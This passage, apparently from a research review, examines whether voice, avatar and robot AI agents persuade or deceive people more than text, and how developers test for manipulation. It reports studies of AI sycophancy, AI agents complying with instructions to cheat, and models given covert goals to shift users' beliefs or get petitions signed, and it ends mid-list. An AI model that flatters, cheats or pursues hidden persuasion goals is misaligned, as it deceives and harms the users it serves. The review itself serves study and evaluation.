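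But text did better in two other studies. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), an experiment with 450 people, the text assistant seemed more human than the voice assistants, and seeming human improved people's opinion of the brand and their intention to buy. Speech also took more mental effort to follow, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Voorveld and Araujo, in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, gave 180 people a scenario in which an assistant recommended something by smart speaker, by voice on a phone or by text on a phone. People found the text most persuasive and worried most about security with the smart speaker.

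Better speech synthesis might explain part of this conflict. Voorveld and colleagues suggest that a synthetic voice has to reach a certain quality before it seems human. If so, the older results may be a poor guide to the voices of 2026, which listeners often mistake for real people. The improvement would remove a disadvantage of speech, but wouldn't necessarily make a good voice more persuasive than good text.

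Speech is also a slow way to deliver information. The unrestricted AI in Hackenburg's experiments wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 replies of 294 words). Saying them at an ordinary 150 words a minute would take nearly 13 minutes, which would leave little time for the other person to speak. A talking avatar may therefore lose part of what makes text so persuasive. But the slowed AI did as well as coached champion debaters, so an avatar limited to a natural speaking pace could still be very persuasive.

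Spoken AI can change people's minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who spoke with an AI changed their views significantly more than people who had a control conversation. They could also read a transcript as they talked, and the experiment did not directly compare speech with text.

In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 123,946 chatbot calls to customers to test which voices sell best. They found no voice that worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones did better than flirtatious ones, and plain statements did better than questions. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. Because the customers were real, this evidence is more relevant to selling than laboratory ratings. But since every customer heard a voice,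 the calls can't show whether a voice sells better than a text message.

### Flattery in spoken conversation

A friendly manner could help an AI persuade people, for example by making them less inclined to argue. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on sycophancy with 616 British adults. Most of them talked for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since retired, about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The AI argued for one side or the other, or had no assigned position. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

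Opinions moved towards whichever side the AI took. On an 11-point scale, the AI moved people by 0.96 points when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.38 when it argued the opposite. When it had no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The AI was told to hold a position if it could, but was never told to persuade anyone.

Frantzi and colleagues used another AI model to check the transcripts for sycophancy, which they defined broadly to include both praise and disagreement too soft or evasive to really challenge the user. The model found sycophancy in 98% of conversations where the AI had no assigned position and in 87% of the others. People in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. But sycophancy had no detectable association with how much their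 opinions changed.

This is weaker evidence against the power of flattery than it may seem. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, so there was little to compare the rest with. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44, which includes an effect as large as that of the AI arguing that feminism had gone too far. The analysis may also have missed an effect because the opinion scale ran from "not far enough" to "too far". If flattery made both arguments more persuasive, it would push the two groups in opposite directions, and the effects could cancel out. An experiment that randomly varied how much the AI flattered people would be a better test.

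The study gives better evidence that people misjudge how an AI treats them. When the AI argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the stated reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the opposite. It also hedged and changed the subject more often. Yet participants rated the two versions about equally persuasive. A pleasant manner may therefore be more effective at hiding a weak argument than at changing people's minds.

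### Mimicry

People tend to like someone more if that person subtly copies their movements, even when they don't notice it. In *Digital chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee tested whether this also works when a computer does the copying. According to The Psychologist, 69 students wore virtual-reality headsets and listened to an argument from a digital agent, shown as a head and shoulders. The agent copied some students' own head movements four seconds later, and for the rest it replayed the head movements of a different student.

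Students rated the mimicking agent more persuasive and more likeable. *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), a news summary of the study, reports that the students knew the speaker wasn't human, but most did not notice the mimicry. Students the agent did not copy sometimes turned their heads until it was out of sight, while those it copied generally kept it in view.

The experiment separated the effect of manner from that of content unusually well, because both groups heard a recorded argument and saw human head movements, and only the timing and source of the movements differed. However, later studies have not consistently reproduced the benefits of virtual mimicry, and some have used different delays. Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues, for example, used a delay of 0.6 seconds, based on research on natural conversation, instead of Bailenson and Yee's four seconds. Mimicry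 may work only under certain conditions, or the original effect may have been partly due to chance.

Mimicry can also make a computer seem human. In an experiment reported in *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), participants tried to tell from simple movements which of two partners was a person. When the computer copied them, they did significantly worse than chance, which suggests that they took the copying as a sign that their partner was human. In a second experiment, people noticed copying more often when the agent moved like their mirror image than when it copied them in other ways.

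Software can also let a speaker do things that no one can do in person. *Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments* describes virtual worlds in which a program can alter someone's movements before others see them. A lecturer could then appear to look every listener in the eye at once.

### Robots

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, engineers at the University of Toronto, tested ten strategies a robot could use to persuade people. In their 2019 study, 200 people guessed how many jelly beans were in a jar while two robots competed to influence them. The most promising strategies were logical appeals and emotional appeals, such as the robot saying it would be happy if the person used its guess.

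In a 2021 study, Saunderson and Nejat had a robot suggest answers to people doing difficult memory and attention tasks. The robot was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than as an authority, and when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. They suggested that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy. A robot's words and role therefore seem to affect how persuasive it is. But the study did not test the same appeals on a screen, so it did not show what a physical body contributes.

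Robots that run on language models can improvise arguments, but there is very little evidence about how well they persuade. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 Turbo to Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures as it speaks. They asked 12 people to divide money among charities, school lessons among subjects and the weight of a meal among ingredients. Pepper then argued for whichever option had received the least, and participants could change their allocation.

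Participants generally found Pepper friendly and competent. They liked its polite reasoning and expressive gestures, but wanted arguments that suited them better. Some complained about slow replies and speech recognition errors. Pepper took about three seconds to answer and could not listen while it was talking, though newer systems have largely solved the problem with interruptions. The researchers rightly drew no statistical conclusions about persuasion because they had so few participants.

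The same research group later used a similar task with agents on a screen. In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues varied what the agent knew in an experiment with 113 people. They found partial evidence that information about the user and the topic made the agent more persuasive, through people's attitudes towards the agent and its message. Giving it a persuasive personality had no significant effect. The study didn't test the effect of a body, but it suggests that researchers comparing a robot with a chatbot should give both the same knowledge.

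### How to isolate the effect of a body

*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) distinguishes what an agent says from how it says it. A face and a voice are part of the delivery, but in a live conversation they can also change what both sides say. In *Future You*, for example, 52.6% of the messages in text conversations were about careers and business advice, while people using voice or the avatar talked more about the meaning of their lives.

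*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) presents software for measuring the overall effect of adding a face to a voice assistant. The software gives a commercial assistant, such as ChatGPT's voice mode, an avatar whose mouth moves in time with the sound. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one or a moving one, while the assistant's voice and the system producing its answers stay the same. Hamada and Gu have tested that the software works, but not yet whether the avatar affects people.

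An experiment of this kind measures a total effect. Let Y be the average change in opinion, which depends on whether there is an avatar and on what the two sides say. Then:

total effect = Y(avatar, conversation with an avatar) − Y(no avatar, conversation without one)

The direct effect of the avatar is the difference it makes when the words, m, are the same:

direct effect = Y(avatar, m) − Y(no avatar, m)

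To find the direct effect, Hamada and Gu recommend fixing the words in advance, for example by playing everyone the same recording. Comparing similar conversations afterwards isn't enough, because the avatar may change who has them. Suppose an avatar encourages people to ask more questions. Without it, only people who care a lot about the topic might ask ten questions, but with it, mildly interested people might too. A comparison of everyone who asked ten questions would then be biased by their different levels of interest, despite random assignment.

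A full experiment could use one argument in several versions, each of which changes as little as possible from the one before:

| Version | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Text that appears all at once | Starting point |
| Text that appears at speaking pace | Slower delivery |
| Recorded speech | A voice in place of text |
| The same speech with a still face | A visible face |
| The same speech with a moving face | Facial and lip movements |
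| The same speech from a robot in the room | A physical body |

Comparing each version with the next would show which change mattered. The effect of moving from an on-screen avatar to a robot is the hardest to isolate, because a robot rarely looks just like the avatar. Researchers would also need about 390 people in each group, compared with 23 in *Future You*, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

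A recording with fixed words can't answer questions, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversation adds a lot to persuasion. Researchers would therefore need a second experiment with live conversations to measure the total effect of a voice, face or body. That figure is more useful to a company choosing between a chatbot and an avatar, or to a regulator worried about that choice.

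Researchers could add some false claims to either experiment and ask participants which claims they believed. The answers would show whether a face makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more likely to believe both kinds.

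## Whether embodied AI removes a protection

### What leakage is worth

The fear that embodied AI removes a protection assumes that people's insincerity often shows in their faces, voices and bodies, and that an AI's face, voice and body give no reliable sign of deception. The assumption about AI is roughly right. An avatar has no fear of being caught that could show on its face, although a false story from an AI can still be vague or contradict itself. The assumption about people is much too strong, since the averages from lie-detection experiments suggest that only about one lie in eight is transparent. Speakers also have no insincerity to reveal unless they know that what they are saying is false, so a company can misinform its own sales staff and have them repeat the falsehood sincerely.

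In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies. If an AI agent gave no signs of lying, so that listeners believed its lies as often as they believe honest people, eight more of its lies in every 100 would succeed than if a person told them.

How much this matters depends on how common lies are. If 100 of 1,000 messages are lies, listeners believe 549 of the 900 truths and 53 of the lies, so 53 of the 602 messages they believe, or 8.8%, are false. Without leakage, they believe 61 of the lies, and the false share rises to 61 of 610, or 10%. The table also gives the calculation for a setting where half of all messages are lies.

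| Lies per 1,000 messages | Signs of lying | Truths believed | Lies believed | Share of believed messages that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | As in people | 549 | 53 | 8.8% |
| 100 | None | 549 | 61 | 10% |
| 500 | As in people | 305 | 265 | 46% |
| 500 | None | 305 | 305 | 50% |

The number of lies told matters far more than how much liars give themselves away. Raising the number of lies from 100 to 115 would be enough for 61 to succeed, even if every sign of lying remained.

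These rates are only illustrative. They come from judges who knew they would hear lies. People who aren't thinking about lies probably catch fewer, so the loss in ordinary conversation would be smaller. Seeing the speaker's face also provides only part of the protection. Adding a picture to the sound raised judges' accuracy by only one point, which widens the gap between truths believed and lies believed by two points. On that figure, seeing the speaker protects people from two lies in 100, and they already lack that protection on the phone.

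### What keeps people from lying

If leakage exposes so few lies, other things must keep people honest. One is that many people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, participants roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. The researchers can't tell who lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

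On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a maximum payment of $1, they earned 62 cents. Honest reports would have earned about 50 cents, so they took only 12 of the 50 extra cents available by lying. Participants were still reluctant to lie when the payoff was raised as much as 500-fold.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. The results were consistent with people wanting both to be honest and to look honest. People exaggerated less when the experimenters could later see the true result. They lied more when a high-paying result was common, which made reporting it less suspicious. Raising its probability from 10% to 60% increased the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points.

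Neither motive depends on the listener being able to read faces. An AI agent, whether a text chatbot or an avatar, has no such motives unless its developers train it to behave as if it did.

Another restraint on deception does depend on physical presence, because speakers are less likely to lie to someone they meet in person. In *I can't lie to your face* (Van Zant and Kray, 2014), 297 participants learned that one option would pay them $12 and another person $10, while a second option would reverse the amounts. Each participant had to send the other person, who knew neither amount, a message saying which option would pay that person more. Some participants chose a message for the experimenter to deliver, while others met the person in a hallway and read it aloud. In person, 83% told the truth, compared with 69% of those who used the experimenter.

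The person in the hallway was a research assistant who stayed silent and kept a neutral expression, and so could not question participants or build rapport with them. Participants did not expect a listener they met to trust them less, which counts against the idea that they feared they would reveal that they were lying. Their written reasons instead showed more moral concern, such as not liking to lie.

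This restraint could protect customers more than leakage does. Suppose the same rates applied to 100 sellers with one chance each to lie, and customers believed 53% of lies. Face to face, 17 sellers would lie and nine would succeed. Through an intermediary, 31 would lie and 16 would succeed. Removing leakage as well would raise the number of successful lies only to 19. However, the stakes in the experiment were just $2, and the true effect could be much smaller than the measured one.

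When a company replaces its salespeople with an avatar, whoever decides what customers hear no longer has to face any of them. The same is true when a company sells through a website or a letter, and the avatar's face does not change that. Customers may become less honest too. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to be dishonest with a machine than with a person, whether or not the machine had humanlike features.

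### Willing accomplices

A dishonest employer also needs employees who will go along with the plan. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for human or AI agents who would report die rolls or taxable income for them. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40% of the time, although obeying would have earned them more. AI models from 2023 and 2024 obeyed about 60 to 95% of the time.

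Machines can also let people benefit from a lie without asking for one. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. Others delegated the reports to a simple program by setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. A manager who tells an AI sales agent to maximise revenue similarly doesn't have to ask it to lie.

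Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026), two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated in nearly every trial. DeepSeek's model cheated 78.3% of the time when a fellow agent was silent, 98.3% after a message from that agent in favour of cheating, and 45.0% after an honest message. These results suggest that a company can decide how honest its sales agent will be by choosing the model, although the tasks did not involve selling. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

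Training can also work in the customer's favour. Anthropic's principles for Claude, reprinted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), allow it to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. A model that reliably followed these rules would be more honest than many salespeople. But the customer usually can't tell whether a model follows such rules, even when it has a face.

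### Reach and reputation

A human liar can talk to only so many people in a day. In a town where 100 salespeople serve 20 customers each, ten who lie to everyone would lie to 200 of the 2,000 customers, or 10%. If one of the ten set up an equally dishonest AI agent that took over 45% of the town's sales, and human liars still made 10% of the remaining sales, the agent would lie to 900 customers and the human liars to 110. About half the town's customers would then hear lies, although nobody had become less honest. An honest agent with the same share of sales would reduce the number who hear lies from 200 to 110.

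A setting could move from the top half of the earlier table to the bottom half in this way even if the agent has no face. *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (University of Sydney, 2025), which is about chatbots, warns of "persuasion without moral inhibitions" and manipulation at scale. A face or voice matters here only if it helps the agent win more customers or persuade more of them.

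Reputation is more closely connected with bodies. A person's face is hard to replace, so customers can recognise a seller who cheated them and warn others about him, but an avatar can have a new face, voice and name the next day. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, suggest reputation models that combine a user's own experience with reports from others. For this to work, each report has to be matched to the right agent, or at least the right company.

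Courts can still punish the company, but the public may be more forgiving. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people seemed to judge someone less harshly for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than to another person. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = .098), so it may be due to chance.

### Choosing an honest manner

Until now, how honest a persuader looks has been partly a matter of luck, and some liars look shifty. This gives listeners a little protection, though probably less than if liars were as likely as anyone else to look shifty, because, as Graham points out, people who look honest may learn that they can get away with lying, while those who are easy to catch may give it up. The financier Bernie Madoff, whose trustworthy manner repeatedly fooled professional investigators, kept a huge fraud going for years.

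A designer can create many avatars and keep the most convincing one. Suppose that a company creates 100 avatars, that listeners on average believe 53% of an avatar's lies, and that this figure varies between avatars with a standard deviation of ten points. If the figures follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so people would believe the most convincing avatar's lies about 78% of the time. This gain of 25 lies in 100 is three times the loss from leakage. The ten-point spread is an assumption, and no experiment has measured it for avatars.

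Finding the best design would not be very hard. Testing 100 avatars 400 times each would take 40,000 conversations, a third as many as in the experiment on sales voices, and chance would typically shift each avatar's score by only about 2.5 points. The company would not have to intend any deception. If it kept whichever avatar sold most, and looking honest helped to sell, it would end up with an honest-looking avatar whether or not what the avatar said was true.

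Researchers already have some of the tools for making robots and avatars look trustworthy. *Facial Anthropomorphic Trustworthiness Scale for Social Robots* (2023) presents a way to measure how trustworthy a robot's face looks. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, found that people rated highly realistic avatars as more trustworthy than less realistic ones. It also suggests that designers can make an avatar more credible with a doctor's white coat or a hospital background.

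A trustworthy appearance may not make people believe more lies, though. In the experiments with webcam avatars, people trusted the speakers less but did not call them liars more often. The test of sales voices also found no voice that worked best everywhere. Companies have always hired charming salespeople, but they could not copy the most convincing one's manner to every branch or give her a different face for each customer.

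Text can also convey a manner. Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent can appear confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it has shown any competence. But faces, voices and gestures give designers many more things to vary, which is one of the better reasons to worry about embodied AI in particular.

### Friends and partners

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from strangers, and people may read their friends better. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) followed 45 pairs of students who had known each other for about a month. One friend watched funny and sad film clips, sometimes showing real reactions and sometimes faking the opposite. The other watched recordings of their friend and of strangers, and judged which reactions were real. They were right 61% of the time about their friends and 48% of the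 time about strangers.

If people are equally accurate on real and faked reactions, 61% accuracy means that they accept 61 of every 100 real reactions and 39 of every 100 fakes. If a friend stopped giving any signs, people would accept the friend's fakes as often as real reactions, or 22 more in every 100. That increase is nearly three times the increase for lies told by strangers.

When the friends came back five months later, accuracy had risen from 56% to 66% among the 25 pairs who felt close. The judges were still right only 56% of the time when they saw the first session's recordings again, so accuracy seems to have improved because the friends on screen had become easier to read. A person could talk to an AI companion every day for months and come to feel close to it, but its face would become easier to read only if someone designed it that way.

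The rise from 56% to 66% was marginally significant (p = .09), and nobody in the experiment was trying to exploit a friend. The overall advantage of friends over strangers is better supported, but when friends faked their reactions, judges were not significantly better at guessing their real feelings than they were with strangers. Friends may prefer not to notice some things. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of lies to friends are meant to protect or please them.

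Experiments on cooperation give another reason to think the loss could be larger than eight in 100. If people predict a partner's choice with about 60% accuracy, they trust 60 of 100 cooperators and 40 of 100 cheats. A cheat who seemed just like a cooperator would therefore win trust 20 more times in 100. But the 60% figure is uncertain, and some of that accuracy may come from partners' promises rather than their faces.

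If Robert Frank is right that guilt makes people keep their word, a human partner has both a readable face and a sense of guilt that restrains them. An avatar's guilty expression is not evidence of such restraint, so a user would have to look for it elsewhere, perhaps in the agent's training or in a contract with the company behind it.

The case that embodied AI removes a real protection is therefore strongest where an agent replaces a friend or long-term business partner, and weak where it replaces a stranger selling phones.

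### The protections that remain

People mostly discover lies from evidence and from other people, and neither depends on the speaker's face. A customer can still look up a price, read the contract or ask who is paying for the advice. But the unrestricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and checking them all at two minutes each would take more than an hour. A talking avatar would probably make fewer claims because speech is slower, but customers would find them harder to review without a transcript.

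Machines can leave better evidence than people do, which Köbis and colleagues mention as a reason why delegating to machines might increase dishonesty less than they fear. A salesman can deny what he said in a showroom, but a company can keep a recording of every conversation its avatar has. This protects customers only if they, or someone acting for them, can get the recordings.

People may also be warier of machines. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people. But it discusses them as examples of exploitation, and people who exploit a machine do not necessarily distrust it. Wariness also depends on knowing that the other party is a machine. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people who did not know whether their partner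 was a human or a language model made choices that produced about the same payoffs as the choices of people who knew their partner was human (0.71 against 0.69 on the study's index).

People who know they are talking to an AI may not stay wary of it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that knowing a speaker is a computer may not stop users from responding as if it had a human mind. In *Avatars versus the people* (2025), some viewers called avatar faces "eerie" or "strange" without realising they were avatars, but others doubted real faces. Any such unease may fade as avatars become common.

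General distrust also has a drawback, because people would reject more true statements. If they believed 53% of an avatar's true statements and 53% of its lies, its lies would succeed no more often than a person's, but people would reject eight more of every 100 true statements. If nine-tenths of the avatar's statements were true, then in every 1,000 statements people would reject 72 more truths and believe eight fewer lies.

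### Misplaced confidence

Relying on faces can leave people worse off if it replaces better ways of checking. Suppose that checking a car's papers exposes 80% of a dealer's lies. A customer who checked the papers half the time would expose 40 lies in 100. If the dealer's honest-looking face reassured the customer enough that they checked only 30% of the time, they would expose 24. Sixteen more lies would succeed, twice as many as leakage normally stops.

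No experiment has measured this trade-off, but people's confidence in their judgments is almost unrelated to their accuracy. When people know each other well, greater confidence may even go with lower accuracy. Morris and colleagues describe a study of couples in which people who were more confident that they could read their partner believed more of what the partner said and were less accurate at detecting lies. An example in Scientific American is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who met Hitler in 1938 and came away thinking that Hitler would keep his word.

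An avatar could weaken or exploit this habit. In the webcam experiments, people who saw avatars paid less attention to eyes and facial expressions and more to the voice and the story, and were about as accurate as before. A customer who knows that an avatar's smile means nothing may do the same and also ask for the papers. But if the avatar looks human enough for the customer to trust their instincts, they may skip the papers as they would with a human dealer, and they would lose the small chance of spotting a lie from the dealer's face.

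## Testing for manipulation without relying on users to notice

If people can't tell when an avatar is misleading them, a developer can't show that its avatar is safe by asking users whether they felt manipulated. But user surveys are cheap, and the developer may be tempted to report that hardly anyone did.

### Why users' impressions are poor evidence

Manipulation often works only while the target doesn't notice it, so people tend to complain about the attempts that failed. Suppose two sales agents each talk to 100 customers. The first is clumsy, so 40 customers feel manipulated and only five buy something they don't need. The second is subtle, so two feel manipulated and 30 buy something they don't need. Judged by complaints, the second agent looks 20 times safer, although it does six times as much harm.

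People can also feel manipulated by an honest agent, for instance one that tells them their savings won't last. Complaints of pressure are still worth investigating, but a lack of complaints is not evidence that no manipulation occurred.

### What to measure instead

The basic measurement is how much a conversation changes what people believe. Researchers ask participants to rate a belief before and after, and randomly assign some of them to a control conversation about something else. Then:

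effect = average change after the persuasive conversation − average change after the control conversation

Without the control group, researchers would also count changes that happen because people have thought about the topic or answered the same question twice.

A change in belief isn't necessarily bad, since good teachers change people's beliefs too. Researchers therefore also need to know whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Suppose an avatar raises average belief in its true claims from 60 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and in its false claims from 40 to 60. People have learned something from it, but they now distinguish its true claims from its false ones less well, because the gap in average belief has halved from 20 points to 10.

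Researchers should also record what people do, such as what they buy, sign or reveal about themselves, and whether it serves their own aims, which researchers can find out beforehand. If a customer wants a basic phone for under £200 and leaves with a £600 one, the agent may have done harm even if every claim it made was true. But the customer may have learned of a good reason to spend more, so researchers could later show them all the facts, including the agent's goal, and ask whether they would choose the same phone again.

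Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue that trying to manipulate someone is a harm even if it fails, because it is an attempt to get around their reasoning. That is a reason to count attempts as well as effects, but neither measure can replace the other.

### Manipulative tactics and changed beliefs

Counting attempts is easier, because an AI model can flag manipulative tactics in transcripts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these flags show how much people's beliefs change. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 conversations in which people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the assistant had a hidden goal, which could be harmful (encouraging unnecessary spending) or benign (pointing out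 cheaper options). Some assistants also had a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Eight of the nine scores were almost unrelated to the size of the belief change, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. With this many conversations, a true correlation much stronger than 0.1 is unlikely for any of these eight. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of only 0.14.

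The measure of belief change was noisy, however, because it counted any movement on the scale, including movement away from the assistant's goal. This would weaken the correlations even if the tactics mattered. GPT-4o also judged conversations in which it had been the assistant.

Shen and colleagues had more success when they asked four AI models to predict people's final ratings directly. The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models knew each person's starting rating, which by itself helps predict the change, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to move down than up. Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, while GPT-4o predicted a rise of 2.0 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1. Newer models may do better, but developers would still need to check their predictions against measurements from people.

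Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gap between tactics and effects. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided information.

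In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it was not. Yet participants in the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often they changed their views or agreed to sign a petition. Both groups did so more often than people who read the cards. Instructions to manipulate made more difference on some of the other topics, such as supplements, where they led more people to switch their preferred product.

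Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to have less effect on people, while those that maligned other groups tended to have more. A model may use guilt when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that has tested its agent on British voters can't assume that Indian investors will react the same way.

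### Petitions and donations

A change in belief also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants exchanged typed messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to get them to sign a real petition, on a topic such as nuclear weapons or pig farming, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered their name and email address and submitted the petition.

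The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants could also donate part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and those who had talked about the petition gave about 8p more. Signing and donating are real actions, but signing takes little effort and the researchers paid people to stay in the conversation.

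The versions of the AI that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both figures are very imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. The first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

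The results for one strategy, giving people facts about the issue, are more convincing. It was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others. Participants' own impressions were also a limited guide. In the first experiment, the versions that people said had taught them most also changed attitudes most (r = 0.87), but they did not get more signatures (r = −0.15).

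The AI mainly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the petition, and mainly got signatures from people who did. A sales agent could likewise get a customer who already likes a car to sign a contract that afternoon without changing their opinion of the car, and a test that measured only opinions would miss this.

### What AI companies test

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google would then require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model widely.

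This threshold concerns large-scale misuse, so a shop's avatar could persuade thousands of customers to buy overpriced warranties without coming near it. Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach the threshold, partly because it thinks society can defend itself against such misuse. Research on lie detection suggests that this defence can't depend mainly on individual users noticing manipulation.

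Google used Akbulut and colleagues' methods to produce the manipulation results in its Gemini 3 Pro model card. The experiments used only text, and the researchers list audio and video as future work.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. The April 2025 version dropped that category and left persuasion to other measures, such as OpenAI's rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

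OpenAI had already tested how well an AI voice could change political opinions. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 3,800 Americans either listened to political audio clips or had spoken conversations, with either the AI or a person as the speaker. The AI's conversations shifted opinions 65% as much as the human ones, and its clips 78% as much. A week later, the AI's effect had almost disappeared. Because the test compared the AI with human speakers, it does not show how much the voice added to the words. Voice models have also improved a lot since.

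The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Its description includes influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect, so a lack of complaints would not rule it out. The code also calls for tests in the modalities relevant to each risk, which for a talking avatar would presumably include sound and video. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they have to measure smaller effects and estimate the larger harms from those.

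Some recent safety reports cover related risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests of user wellbeing, bias and integrity. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for the next version also covers malicious influence campaigns. But a model could refuse to help with every such campaign and still manipulate the person talking to it.

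In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory measured how well AI models persuade one another and developed a training method that reduced the resulting changes of opinion by up to 62%. Such tests cost little and put nobody at risk, but AI models may not react as people do. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated users behaved differently.

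The PUPPET study, Google's experiments and the petition experiments all tested text. OpenAI's test used a voice but no face, and none of these studies used a robot.

### A model evaluation

Suppose that a company wants to sell phone contracts through an AI agent, which could be a chatbot, a voice, an avatar or a robot in a shop. An evaluation could work like this:

1. **Write the claims.** The researchers invent a phone contract and write 12 claims about it, for example about its exit fee. Each claim has a true and a false version. A computer randomly gives every participant six true claims and six false ones, and the wording is the same whether they read it or hear it.
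2. **Prepare the agents.** The voice, the avatar and the robot each come in a neutral version and an optimised one. To find the optimised one, the researchers try out many designs on a separate group of people and keep the one whose false claims people believe most often. With plain text, that makes seven versions. An eighth group has a control conversation about something else.
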